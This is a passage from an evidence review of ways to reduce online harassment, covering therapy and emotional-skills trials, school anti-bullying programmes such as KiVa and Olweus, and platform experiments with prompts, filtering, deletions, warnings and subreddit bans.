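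All these figures depend on what the men told interviewers, and treated men might have been more eager to look reformed. To check, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men after the one-year survey, then judged whether each man had stolen, gambled, used marijuana or been homeless. They found no sign that treated men had hidden more than untreated men.

### Lessons about feelings

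The evidence on cyberbullying comes mostly from studies of pupils. *Development of Emotional Skills in Adolescents to Prevent Cyberbullying* (Schoeps, Villanueva and colleagues, 2018) tested a course for Spanish pupils aged 12 to 15. A psychologist taught eleven 50-minute lessons over three months. The first six were about recognising, naming and expressing feelings, and the other five about managing them. In each lesson, the pupils started from an emotional experience, found a way to represent it, and then discussed how to use what they had learned in other situations. At home, they filled in a worksheet about their day.

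On a scale of online aggression from 10 to 40, the average score of pupils who took the course fell from 12.8 to 11.5, while the control group's rose from 12.4 to 14.0. Six months later, the averages were 11.4 for the pupils who took the course and 12.8 for the control group.

More than half of the relative improvement at the end of the course came from the control group getting worse. The course may have kept the pupils who took it from getting worse too. But the researchers assigned whole classes, rather than individual pupils, to the course or the control group, so a few quarrels in the control classes could also have produced the difference. The analysis covers only 148 of the 360 pupils who started. If the most aggressive pupils were more likely to drop out of the course than out of the control group, the course would have looked better than it was.

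### Changing beliefs about other people

Someone who thinks bullies are bad by nature may see revenge as the only answer. *Effects of an incremental theory of personality intervention* tested a single lesson of less than an hour that aimed to change this belief. The trial included 858 pupils aged 12 to 17 in the Basque Country, 452 of whom got the lesson.

The pupils first read an article about evidence that people's brains and behaviour can change, and wrote three sentences explaining it. They then read what other pupils had written. Finally, they described a time when someone at school had rejected or disappointed them, imagined the same thing happening to another pupil, and wrote what they would say to help that pupil see that people can change. The lesson did not include any instruction to stop bullying, because teenagers often resist adults who try to change their behaviour. The control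 group read and wrote about how the brain works and how pupils get used to a new school building.

Over the following year, neither bullying nor cyberbullying fell significantly more among pupils who had the lesson than in the control group. But the results differed by age. Among pupils younger than about 14 and a half, cyberbullying stayed almost level after the lesson (from 1.20 to 1.15 on a 27-point scale), while it rose in the control group (from 0.88 to 1.45). This is a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. Older pupils who had the lesson did slightly worse than the control group, though that could be chance.

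The lesson also weakened the link between being cyberbullied and cyberbullying others. In the control group, each extra point on the scale for being cyberbullied went with 0.70 extra points for cyberbullying others, compared with 0.45 among pupils who had the lesson. The researchers suggest that pupils who believe people can change are less eager for revenge. That could help in a quarrel where both sides retaliate, but Ruth has done nothing for Colin to avenge.

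Empathy training tries to change how people see those they hurt. Salem, Al-Huwailah and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic Skills Training As a Means of Reducing Cyberbullying among Adolescents*, chose 217 pupils in Alexandria, Egypt, who scored low on empathy and high on bullying. All received CBT over Zoom, but for 98 of them it focused on empathy. The programme had 20 sessions, in which pupils played the part of another person, told stories about their own lives and gave one another feedback. The average score for bullying others fell from 26.0 to 16.0 in the empathy group and from 25.2 to 22.5 in the group that received general CBT.

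This leaves a suspiciously large gap of nearly two standard deviations, many times the effect of the therapy in Liberia. The researchers matched the two groups but do not say they assigned pupils at random, and they relied on pupils' self-reports. The paper also reports an impossible standard deviation of about 11 years for the ages of pupils who were all between 12 and 16. The study is weak evidence that empathy training works.

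### Did people become happier, or more skilled?

Only the trials in Liberia and Spain measured wellbeing, a relevant skill and aggression. The table shows the difference between the treated and control groups, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Wellbeing | Skill | Aggression or antisocial behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, therapy only, after ten years | +0.09 | +0.18 | −0.20 |
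| Liberia, therapy and cash, after ten years | +0.21* | +0.12 | −0.25* |
| Spain, end of the course | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.60* |
| Spain, six months later | +0.22* | +0.61* | −0.38* |

In Liberia, wellbeing means an index of mental health and the skill is self-control. In Spain, they are satisfaction with life and managing emotions.

A sceptic could argue that these programmes worked by teaching skills, and that happiness had little to do with it. The Liberian men who received only therapy seem to have become less antisocial, though their mental health hardly improved. In Spain, online aggression had fallen by the end of the course, when the pupils were no more satisfied with their lives than the control group, so the later rise in satisfaction cannot have caused that fall. Schoeps and colleagues also found no significant relationship between changes in cyberbullying and changes in life satisfaction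 after six months.

But the same figures are a problem for the sceptic too. The Spanish pupils had not improved at managing their emotions by the end of the course either, at least according to the questionnaire. In Liberia, the gains in self-control after ten years could have been due to chance.

In the Liberian group that received therapy and cash, mental health improved by 0.21 standard deviations and antisocial behaviour fell by 0.25. By the *a* × *b* rule, *b* would have to be about 1.2 for better mental health to explain the whole fall, and about 2 for self-control to do so. Neither value is plausible, since a simple correlation between two measures cannot be stronger than 1. However, these estimates are imprecise, and a poor questionnaire can make a real change look smaller than it was. Mental health and self-control could both have contributed, as could thinking more about the future,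 which improved by 0.25 standard deviations in the same group. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not separate the causes.

One argument for improving wellbeing is that anger is itself unpleasant, so calming exercises, which have some of the best average results, relieve one kind of distress. Skills can also make people happier. In the Spanish trial, the course improved emotional skills by 0.24 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of skill went with 0.44 more life satisfaction, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.10. If Colin learned to control his temper, he might keep more of his friends and feel less lonely, which might help him stay civil, but his happiness would have come from the skill.

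Anyone who designs a treatment needs to know which explanation is right, even if Ruth only cares that the insults stop. A chatbot designed to cheer Colin up would differ from one that makes him practise waiting before he posts, and there is better evidence for the second. To test the first properly, researchers would have to treat harassers' depression or loneliness without teaching them anything about anger.

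### Trials with people who harass others online

In 2021, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health searched for controlled studies of treatments for people who commit or suffer abuse online. The search, described in *Treatment interventions for people who experience or perpetrate cyber violence*, produced 10,708 references. Only two studies met the criteria, and one of those was about targets of abuse.

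The only study of harassers involved 12 pupils at a vocational school in Indonesia. Pupils who received brief counselling focused on finding solutions scored about 7 points lower for online aggression than the comparison group, which averaged 55. The reviewers rated the certainty of this result very low, partly because they could not tell how the pupils were divided into groups. They thought therapies for offline violence might plausibly help people who are abusive online, but found too little evidence to know.

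NIPH left out prevention programmes. Courses like the Spanish one teach whole classes, in which most pupils may never have harassed anybody, so trials of them are a poor substitute for trials with harassers.

A convincing trial would have to be large. By the 16/*d*² rule, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2, as large as that of therapy alone in Liberia. If only 12% of the people they invited agreed to take part, as in the chatbot study by Foote and colleagues, they would have to invite about 6,700 harassers. Moderators would also have to keep removing Colin's insults during the trial, which might change his behaviour before the course did.

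## How do discipline, bystander training and support compare offline?

In schools, telling a harasser to stop works about as well as asking him to help the target, and doing both may work better. Training bystanders makes them somewhat more likely to step in, but there is much less evidence that harassers then stop. Most schools combine discipline, bystander training and support, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

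### What a whole-school programme does

KiVa is a Finnish anti-bullying programme that lasts a full school year. It is based on research suggesting that pupils bully to gain status, and that classmates encourage them, either actively or by doing nothing. Much of the programme is therefore aimed at bystanders, as *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* explains.

In KiVa, pupils have ten 90-minute lessons, one a month, with film clips, discussions and exercises. Welsh schools usually split these into 20 shorter lessons, about one a fortnight, according to *Effectiveness and micro-costing of the KiVa school-based bullying prevention programme in Wales*. Pupils also play online games about bullying. Staff wear high-visibility vests in the playground to remind children that they are in a KiVa school.

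Garandeau, Vartio and colleagues (2016), in *School Bullies' Intention to Change Behavior Following Teacher Interventions*, describe how a team of about three adults handles a report of bullying. The team first checks that this is bullying and not just a quarrel, then talks to the target. Next, it calls in the bullies without warning, so that they can't discuss the matter with their friends beforehand. The class teacher asks a few kind classmates to support the target. At follow-up meetings about two weeks later, the team asks both sides whether the bullying has stopped.

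The Olweus Bullying Prevention Program, which began in Norway, is older and relies more on adults. A committee of staff, parents and local people oversees it, and staff meet regularly to discuss bullying. The school and each class adopt rules against bullying. Adults watch the places where it usually happens, talk seriously with the harassers and involve the parents.

### How much bullying the programmes prevent

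The first randomised trial of KiVa included more than 8,000 Finnish pupils aged 9 to 12. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* reports that the trial's odds ratios were 0.68 for being a target and 0.82 for bullying others. At those ratios, if 20 in 100 pupils would be targets without KiVa, about 15 would be with it. If 10 in 100 would bully others without KiVa, about 8 would with it.

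*The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) tested KiVa in UK primary schools and found a weaker effect. The University of Oxford reports a 13% reduction in bullying. The trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many pupils were absent, and the researchers think this may have affected the result.

Across about 100 evaluations of school anti-bullying programmes, bullying of others fell by 19–20% and victimisation by 15–16%, but results varied widely between programmes. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* estimates that the Olweus programme reduced bullying of others by about 26% and KiVa by about 9%. In evaluations of ViSC, a programme from Vienna, bullying rose by about 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

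Olweus may lead partly because of how researchers evaluated it. Many of the Norwegian evaluations compared pupils of a given age with pupils who had been that age at the same school before the programme started. If bullying was falling anyway, the programme would appear to have caused the fall. Fox, Farrington and Ttofi, in *Successful Bullying Prevention Programs*, found relatively small effects in randomised experiments and larger ones in weaker designs like this one.

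*What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?* (Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues, 2022) provides another check on the averages because it uses the original data, the individual answers of 39,793 pupils. The programmes reduced being bullied by 0.14 standard deviations and bullying others by only 0.07. The effect on bullying others corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.88, which would reduce the number of regular harassers from 8 in 100 pupils to about 7. The averages are small partly because most pupils never bully anybody and so have no room to improve.

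The benefit also depended on age. The odds of bullying others fell by 29% among children under 12 but did not fall among older pupils. Hensums and colleagues suggest this is because adolescents care more about status and are less willing to accept adults' authority. If so, lessons designed for young children are a poor model for dealing with an adult like Colin. But only about a third of the research teams that Hensums and colleagues contacted shared their data, so the results may not apply to every programme.

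Estimates for cyberbullying vary even more. A meta-analysis of 50 studies with 45,371 participants found that school programmes reduced cyberbullying by 0.18 standard deviations and victimisation by 0.13. *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* (2025) pooled 30 studies and found reductions of 0.45 and 0.33, about two and a half times as large. In the second analysis, studies that did not randomly assign pupils reported larger effects, so the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. Even a reduction of 0.18 would be worthwhile if a school could achieve it with ordinary lessons.

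### Which parts do the work?

In 2011, the criminologists Maria Ttofi and David Farrington compared school anti-bullying programmes with and without particular components. Bullying fell further in programmes with firm discipline, meetings with parents and better playground supervision. Work with peers, such as training pupils to mediate or to support others, was associated with an increase in the number of pupils being bullied.

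This seemed to favour rules over help from classmates, but other researchers objected. The Olweus programme includes firm discipline and had large effects, but Johander, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *Different Approaches to Address Bullying in KiVa Schools*, point out that nobody knows whether the discipline or something else in the programme produced them. They add that Ttofi and Farrington did not record which programmes used gentler talks with harassers, so their analysis could not show that discipline works better than such talks.

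Ttofi and Farrington replied that Olweus did not explain the link between discipline and fewer children being bullied. They also said critics had misunderstood the term "discipline". They meant sanctions from adults who remain warm towards the child, including serious talks, a visit to the head teacher and loss of privileges, but no harsh punishment. They cited other evaluations of work with peers in which pupils liked the schemes but bullying did not fall, and sometimes rose.

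Later analyses have not settled the matter. Gaffney and colleagues' *What works in anti-bullying programs?* compared components again. According to Hensums and colleagues, it found that programmes did better if they had an anti-bullying policy, classroom rules, information for parents, work with targets and informal involvement of peers. Rules still looked useful, but so did some kinds of work with peers. *Research Review*, a meta-analysis of these programmes' effects on anxiety and depression, found larger improvements in programmes that involved peers. A component could therefore help targets feel better even if it did little to stop harassers.

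Hensums and colleagues found that pupils had higher odds of being bullied (an odds ratio of 2.4) and of bullying others (5.9) in programmes that relied only on a positive approach, such as raising empathy, than in programmes that had no disciplinary method. But the second estimate was very uncertain, as the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27, and the finding depended on four individual studies.

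They also found that pupils who already regularly bullied others reported more bullying after programmes with school assemblies and extra playground supervision. Perhaps public attention made them angry or raised their status, or perhaps they learned what counts as bullying and reported it more honestly. By contrast, playground supervision had looked helpful in Ttofi and Farrington's analysis.

### Why these comparisons are weak

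Researchers risk contradictions like these whenever they compare whole programmes to judge their parts. Suppose five programmes with firm discipline reduce bullying by 25% on average, and five without it reduce bullying by 15%. If the first five also hold parent meetings and last twice as long, discipline might explain none of the extra 10 percentage points. The programmes may also differ in country, kinds of pupils and methods of evaluation.

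Researchers who test 20 components at the usual threshold should also expect one to look significant by chance, even if none of them matters. They usually learn what a programme contains from its manual, which can be a poor guide to what teachers do. Johander and colleagues found that between a quarter and a third of Finnish KiVa schools used their own version of the talks with harassers.

The solution is to assign the components themselves at random. In a factorial trial, researchers might divide 80 schools into four groups of 20:

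| | No bystander lessons | Bystander lessons |
|---|---|---|
| **No firm discipline** | 20 schools | 20 schools |
| **Firm discipline** | 20 schools | 20 schools |

Researchers would measure the effect of discipline by comparing the 40 schools that have it with the 40 that don't. Half the schools in each group also have bystander lessons, so the lessons cannot explain the difference. Researchers could use the same 80 schools to test whether the lessons work, and whether discipline works better alongside them. Hensums and colleagues recommend trials of this kind.

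### Confront the harasser, or ask for help?

In the KiVa trials, researchers in Finland randomised one component, telling half the schools to confront harassers and the other half not to.

In a confronting talk, the adult tells the pupil that the school knows what he has done, that it does not allow bullying, and that he must stop immediately. In a non-confronting talk, the adult describes how bad things are for the target, without blaming anyone, and asks the pupil what might improve the situation. Both talks end with the pupil committing to do something.

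Garandeau, Poskiparta and Salmivalli (2014), in *Tackling Acute Cases of School Bullying in the KiVa Anti-Bullying Program*, analysed 339 cases from 65 schools. In 78% of cases, targets said the bullying had stopped. Neither confronting the bullies nor the gentler approach was better overall, but confronting worked better in secondary schools and where the bullying had started recently. The secondary school result is surprising because some advocates of the gentler approach had thought it especially suitable for adolescents.

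This is good evidence about which kind of talk to choose, but much weaker evidence that talking works. Every harasser in the study got a talk, so nobody knows how many would have stopped without one. The targets also gave their answers to a teacher who had just tried to help them, and some may have answered to please the teacher.

A confronting talk states a rule clearly, with no suspension attached. In a non-confronting talk, the harasser is asked to care about the target's distress, but his own isn't addressed. A moderator using the non-confronting approach with Colin would tell him that Ruth has nearly stopped posting and ask what he could do about it, but she wouldn't ask about his divorce. The result therefore doesn't show that punishment and therapy work equally well.

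In a 2016 study, Garandeau and colleagues asked harassers about these talks immediately afterwards, using an anonymous questionnaire that pupils sealed in an envelope. The more pupils felt that the adult had condemned the bullying, or had tried to make them feel for the target, the more they intended to stop. Feeling personally blamed made no significant difference. Their intention to stop was weakest when they felt the adult had done little of either, and each approach mattered most when the other was missing.

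These results come from 341 questionnaires returned by only 28 of the 78 schools. Good intentions may also have no effect, as seems to have happened in the chatbot study by Foote and colleagues.

To investigate why the talks might work, Johander, Turunen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Student Perceptions of Teachers’ Condemning of the Bullying and Empathy-Raising*, asked 277 pupils aged about 13 to imagine that they had bullied a classmate, then showed them a video of a teacher talking to them about it. Pupils who said they would feel guilty or sad were more likely to say they would stop, but shame made no difference. This fits the earlier result that condemning the behaviour helps and blaming the child does not, because guilt is about what a person did and shame is about what kind of person they are. The study only covered imagined bullying, so pupils may respond differently in real cases.

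### Do the improvements last?

Laninga-Wijnen, Huisman and colleagues (2025), in *Do Targeted Interventions Diminish Victimization?*, compared condemning talks, empathy-raising talks and a combination of the two. Staff at 20 Finnish schools recorded each step in a phone app, including what 274 targets told them about two weeks later:

| | Condemning | Empathy-raising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
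| Number of targets | 113 | 117 | 44 |
| Bullying stopped | 64.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% |
| Bullying decreased | 21.9% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| No change, or worse | 13.3% | 11.7% | 8.4% |

The combined approach looks best, but the differences in how often bullying stopped were not statistically significant. Each school also kept its usual approach, so the differences might reflect the schools rather than the approaches. Staff had to intervene again in about 10% of cases at schools that used condemning talks, and in none at schools that used the combined approach.

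Laninga-Wijnen and colleagues then added a comparison group, which the earlier studies had lacked. They matched each target who had received help with a pupil who had said in surveys that they were being bullied, but whose case no team had handled. The matched pupils were similar in age, sex, anxiety, popularity and how badly they were bullied. By the end of the school year, bullying had fallen no further for the targets who had received help than for the others, whichever type of talk the staff had used.

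This makes it much less impressive that 88% of targets reported an improvement after two weeks. The bullying might have eased anyway, or returned once the adults stopped watching. But the comparison is far from perfect. About half the pupils missed at least one survey, so the researchers estimated many answers statistically. Teachers may also have given the pupils who were treated worse help that the surveys didn't record.

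A Dutch trial described by Laninga-Wijnen and colleagues had a similar result. Teachers formed support groups of six to eight children around targets of bullying, including the harassers, the target's friends and other kind classmates. At first, 29% of targets said the bullying had stopped and 55% said it had decreased. But by the end of the school year, targets with a support group reported more bullying than those without one.

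A simple precaution against relapse is to check again later. In their 2020 study of 1,221 schools, Johander and colleagues found that staff and targets thought the talks worked better where staff always held follow-up meetings. Schools that used their own version of the talks got worse results than schools that followed the manual. Well-organised schools may do everything better, but a moderator who warned Colin could easily look at his posts again two weeks later, and Ruth could tell the moderator whether he had switched to private messages.

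### What bystander training changes

Bystander training is meant to turn onlookers into defenders. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, lists typical methods, including classroom role-play, filmed re-enactments, and software that simulates a social situation and gives pupils feedback on their choices.

Two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether bystander training works. One, from 2021, covered nine studies of school programmes against cyberbullying and found no significant effect on whether pupils intervened online, though programmes that tried to arouse empathy did better. *The Effectiveness of Interventions on Bullying and Cyberbullying Bystander*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, covered 49 studies and found an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations.

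Both may be right, because Chen and colleagues included bullying in person as well as online, and college students as well as schoolchildren. It may be easier to help someone in a classroom, where a pupil can sit next to the target, than in a comment thread full of strangers. The earlier analysis also had only nine studies, so it could have missed a modest effect.

But the larger analysis may exaggerate the benefit. It found that the effective programmes included those with fewer than 100 participants and those lasting less than a month. Suppose the true effect is 0.25 and a trial has 50 people in each group. The result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.39, so every significant result from a trial of that size overstates the true effect by more than half. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, small trials will raise the average effect.

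More importantly, these studies measured what bystanders do. A programme could double the number of pupils who object to bullying without reducing the bullying, if the harasser ignores them or moves somewhere nobody is watching. Similarly, the review *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* found that training led people to intervene more often, but did not find that participants committed fewer assaults.

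Having a defender may also help less than people expect. In one study of bullied pupils, about three-quarters said someone defended them. At most points in the study, these pupils had fewer psychological problems and were bullied less than undefended pupils, but neither problem improved faster for them over time. Perhaps pupils are more willing to defend a classmate who is already doing fairly well.

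A defender could still be a comfort to Ruth. Whether supportive replies also change what harassers post online is a separate question.

### Punishment and repair

None of the talks with harassers in Finland involved serious punishment. Zero-tolerance policies impose a fixed, serious penalty such as suspension, even for a first or minor offence. An American Psychological Association task force reviewed these policies in the 2000s and found no good evidence that they made schools safer.

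Better evidence is hard to get because pupils who are suspended already differ from those who aren't. If they get into more trouble afterwards, the suspension may have made them worse, or they may have been heading for trouble anyway. Suspension also gives the target a few days of peace, which a study of the harasser's later behaviour would not measure.

The main alternative to suspension is restorative practice, the school version of restorative justice. In the Learning Together trial, 20 English secondary schools adopted restorative practice, taught social and emotional skills, and set up groups of staff and pupils to review school policy. Another 20 schools carried on as usual. After three years, pupils in the schools that made these changes reported being bullied slightly less, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, but their own aggression was not significantly lower.

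A trial in Pittsburgh randomly assigned 44 schools either to use restorative practice or to continue as before. Over two years, pupils in the restorative schools lost fewer days to suspension, and teachers thought the atmosphere had improved. But neither arrests nor suspensions for violence fell, and academic results got worse among pupils aged roughly 11 to 14.

The fall in suspensions is weak evidence of better behaviour, because staff decide whom to suspend and the programme encouraged them to suspend less often. A forum that replaced bans with conversations would also record fewer bans, even if Ruth received just as many insults.

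### A threat together with an offer of help

Police in some American cities combine sanctions with support, a method called focused deterrence that became famous in Boston in the 1990s. They identify the small number of people responsible for much of the violence, often gang members, and call them to a meeting. The police warn them that any further shooting will bring swift punishment for the whole group. Social workers offer them help with jobs, housing or addiction, and local people, sometimes including the mothers of murdered men, ask them to stop.

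A review of 24 evaluations found that crime fell moderately on average where police used this approach. However, none was a randomised trial, and the more careful evaluations found smaller effects. Cities often adopt such a programme after an unusually violent year, when violence would probably fall anyway. The evaluations also cannot separate the effects of the threat, the help and the appeal from neighbours, because everyone at the meeting gets all three.

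For Colin, the equivalent would be a private message that identifies the insults, warns him that he will lose his account if he makes another, and offers him someone to talk to. But the threat would be weaker than one from the police because Colin could open a new account.

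## Do warnings, removals and bans change how harassers behave?

Warnings and removals can reduce later rule-breaking, but most of the effects are modest, and researchers have rarely followed anyone for more than a few weeks. Telling people what they did wrong seems to matter, because hiding their posts without telling them has not changed what they write. Closing a forum has reduced hateful language among members who stay on the site, but researchers know much less about the members who leave.

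A sanction against Colin can help Ruth in two ways. It can deter him, meaning that he holds back because he expects a penalty, or incapacitate him, meaning that he can't insult her even if he wants to. Suppose he writes five insults a day and the moderators suspend him for a week. If he stays away, Ruth avoids 35 insults, even if he comes back just as hostile. If he opens a new account after a day, she avoids only five. Any deterrent effect would show in how he behaves once he can post again.

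Theories of deterrence focus on how certain, quick and severe a punishment is. If a forum punishes one insult in 20 with a week's suspension, the expected penalty for an insult is 7/20 of a day, or about a third of a day. The moderators could double it by catching twice as many insults or by suspending people for two weeks, but criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. That is a problem for deterrence online, where most insults go unpunished. Speed matters because people connect a penalty more easily with something they did a minute ago than with something from last month.

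All this assumes that the harasser thinks about the cost before posting. Someone who posts in a temper may not.

### A pause before posting

The mildest measure is to ask people whether they really want to post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial of this on Twitter, where all three researchers worked at the time. When users tried to send a reply that an algorithm had flagged as offensive, Twitter showed them a prompt with the text and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway, without penalty. A random half of the 219,052 users in the trial never saw the prompt.

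Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.2. They did not send significantly fewer replies overall, so the prompt didn't simply drive people away.

After seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of tweets as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The revisions were often cosmetic. Of the 100 revised tweets that Katsaros and colleagues examined, 37 had become less offensive and 3 more so, 23 had not changed in substance, and 18 had a swear word disguised, for instance with asterisks. Disguised insults are a problem for the main result too, because the algorithm that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies. If it missed them, users would seem to have improved.

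The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. The number of users who composed at least two offensive replies was 4.3% lower in the prompted group, and the number who composed at least five was 12.9% lower. These counts include replies that users cancelled before posting. Some users may have learned to avoid detection by the algorithm, but others had probably become more careful.

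It is somewhat encouraging for anyone dealing with Colin that users who went on to get five or more prompts cancelled their tweet at the first one as often as users who only ever got one (11%). But people took less notice of each further prompt, and Twitter showed each user at most two a day. If Colin responded like the average user, Ruth would still receive about 94 of every 100 insults.

### Hiding posts without telling the author

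Filtering changes what readers see. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom saw a filtered version of the site.

In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after another member reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had already read it, so users with the filter saw only 12% fewer offensive comments than the control group. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid anything that scored 0.7 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

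Neither filter had a significant effect on how often people visited the site, how much they read or how much they posted. People with the filter wrote as many offensive posts and comments as people without it.

Nextdoor randomised who saw the filtered site, and an author's posts stayed visible to everyone in the control group. The trials therefore tested whether people behave better when they see less hostility, but not whether Colin would behave better if the forum hid his posts.

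Even as a test of how readers respond, the Nextdoor trials have a weakness, because offensive posts were rare. In the second trial, only about one in 1,700 of the posts people viewed was offensive. Removing nearly all of them would hardly change anyone's impression of the site, whereas in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, three hostile comments at the top of a thread made a clear difference. People also rarely wrote offensive comments. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is about half the average number of offensive comments written. They could therefore easily have missed a reduction as small as the one from Twitter's prompts.

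The 95% is still a good result for targets. If the forum filtered Colin's posts this well, Ruth would see hardly any of his insults, and he would have no obvious reason to open a new account.

### Removing a comment and warning the author

A platform can't easily run a trial in which it leaves some threats online at random. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied moderation on Facebook without such a trial. A classifier scores each comment on how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold unless readers choose to see all comments. If the score is above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author.

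A regression discontinuity design compares people whose comments fell just above a threshold with people whose comments fell just below it. The comments are nearly the same, so if the two groups behave differently afterwards, the difference in how their comments were handled is probably the reason.

The thresholds don't fully determine which comments are deleted, since users can report a comment with a low score and other checks can keep one with a high score up. The researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 per person.

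Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. The table shows how each treatment changed the number of later comments per author that Facebook hid or deleted. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | Within 7 days | Within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, first offence | −0.12* | −0.19* |
| Deletion, repeat offence | −0.11* | −0.28* |
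| Hiding, first offence | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Hiding, repeat offence | 0.00 | 0.00 |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the next week, so a fall of 0.12 is about half. Those whose comments were deleted also posted about a third fewer comments that week, which explains part of the improvement. But over three or four weeks, only the fall in violations was still significant.

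Facebook also suspended repeat offenders for 24 hours. The researchers left that day out of their count, so the improvement in this group is evidence of deterrence and not just of being unable to post.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by people other than the author. In longer threads it had no significant effect on them. Perhaps the author, after getting a warning, stopped provoking other people. Fear of punishment can't explain the drop, because Facebook gave the others no sign that it had deleted anything. The comment's disappearance probably doesn't explain it either, since Facebook was already hiding most comments just below the deletion threshold.

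These results come from a rule against threats and incitement, which most of Colin's insults wouldn't break. They also rely on Facebook's own systems to identify later violations, so people who learned to word their threats more carefully would appear to have reformed.

### Does it help to tell people?

Grüning and Katsaros think the simplest explanation for the Facebook results is that people know when their comments are deleted but not when they are hidden. This is plausible, since people can't be deterred by a penalty they haven't noticed. If the explanation is right, a forum that silently hides Colin's insults gives up a chance to change his behaviour.

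But deletion and hiding differed in other ways. The deleted comments had higher scores, and a warning from Facebook carries a threat of suspension as well as information. To isolate the effect of the notice, a platform would have to delete comments by two random groups of users and notify only one group.

Katsaros and colleagues cite two studies that support explaining removals and rules to users. In one, Reddit users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have another post removed. In the other, people who received some education about a platform's rules in the week after a removal had fewer posts removed later.

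The wording and the sender may also matter. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 in which a moderator had left a message for a particular user. Most of the users had no further removals. The researchers counted users as compliant unless they kept breaking rules at an unusually high rate or sharply reduced their posting. Compliance was highest after messages from bots, and sharp drops in posting were most common after messages from a shared "modteam" account.

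This doesn't show that Colin would take a bot more seriously than a person, because moderators may leave simple cases, such as a post in the wrong format, to bots and handle hostile users themselves. Zhou and colleagues did compare different kinds of violation. They found that long explanations and addressing the user directly were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations, where emphatic messages about the good of others did better. But they tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

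Platforms may soon have less choice about whether to notify users when removing or demoting their posts, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to do so.

### Warning people that they could lose their accounts

In a 2020 trial on Twitter, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (*Short of Suspension*, 2021) tested a threat of suspension without removing anything. They first looked for accounts that seemed likely to be suspended for hateful language and saved lists of their followers. When Twitter suspended some of these accounts, the researchers picked out 4,327 followers who regularly used hateful words themselves. They publicly warned a random selection of these followers that an account they followed had been suspended and that theirs could be too.

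In the week after people got a warning, the share of their tweets that were hateful fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a drop of about a tenth. For someone who tweeted eight times a day, the average in this group, that means about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets in the week. The researchers found no lasting effect after a month.

The warnings came from accounts that had about 100 followers and could not suspend anyone. A message from Twitter might have worked better or provoked more resentment.

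Yildirim and colleagues also compared six versions of the message. They had expected people to respond more to a warning that stressed what they would lose if suspended, seemed credible, or seemed legitimate, meaning that they would accept it as fair. The differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance, but a polite version that aimed at legitimacy did best, and messages that stressed the loss did worst. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), the polite version acknowledged that "you have every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension, and it reduced hateful language by 15% to 20%.

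The small differences raise doubt about whether people in the experiment were responding to the threat at all, because a harsher threat should have worked better. The researchers suggest that the message may simply have made people think about their language, much as Twitter's prompt did.

### Closing a whole forum

Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, and sometimes closes one without banning its members. In 2015 it closed two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racist abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared their members with other users who had similar accounts.

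Members of the two banned forums were more likely than similar users to stop posting on Reddit altogether. In the forum for mocking fat people, 21% became inactive, compared with 10% of similar users. In the racist forum, 19% did, compared with 16%. Those who stayed used at least 80% fewer hateful words, based on a list that the researchers had checked by hand. Members set up replacement forums, but within weeks these had died out or Reddit had closed them. Hateful language did not increase significantly in the existing forums that members moved to.

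The 80% drop is weaker evidence of changed behaviour than it seems. A member might post 50 comments in the hateful forum, containing 10 slurs, and 50 elsewhere, containing one. If he posts all 100 comments elsewhere after the closure and uses slurs there at the same rate as before, he writes two. His total falls from 11 to 2, or by 82%, because the forum where he used most of his slurs is gone, even though his behaviour elsewhere hasn't changed.

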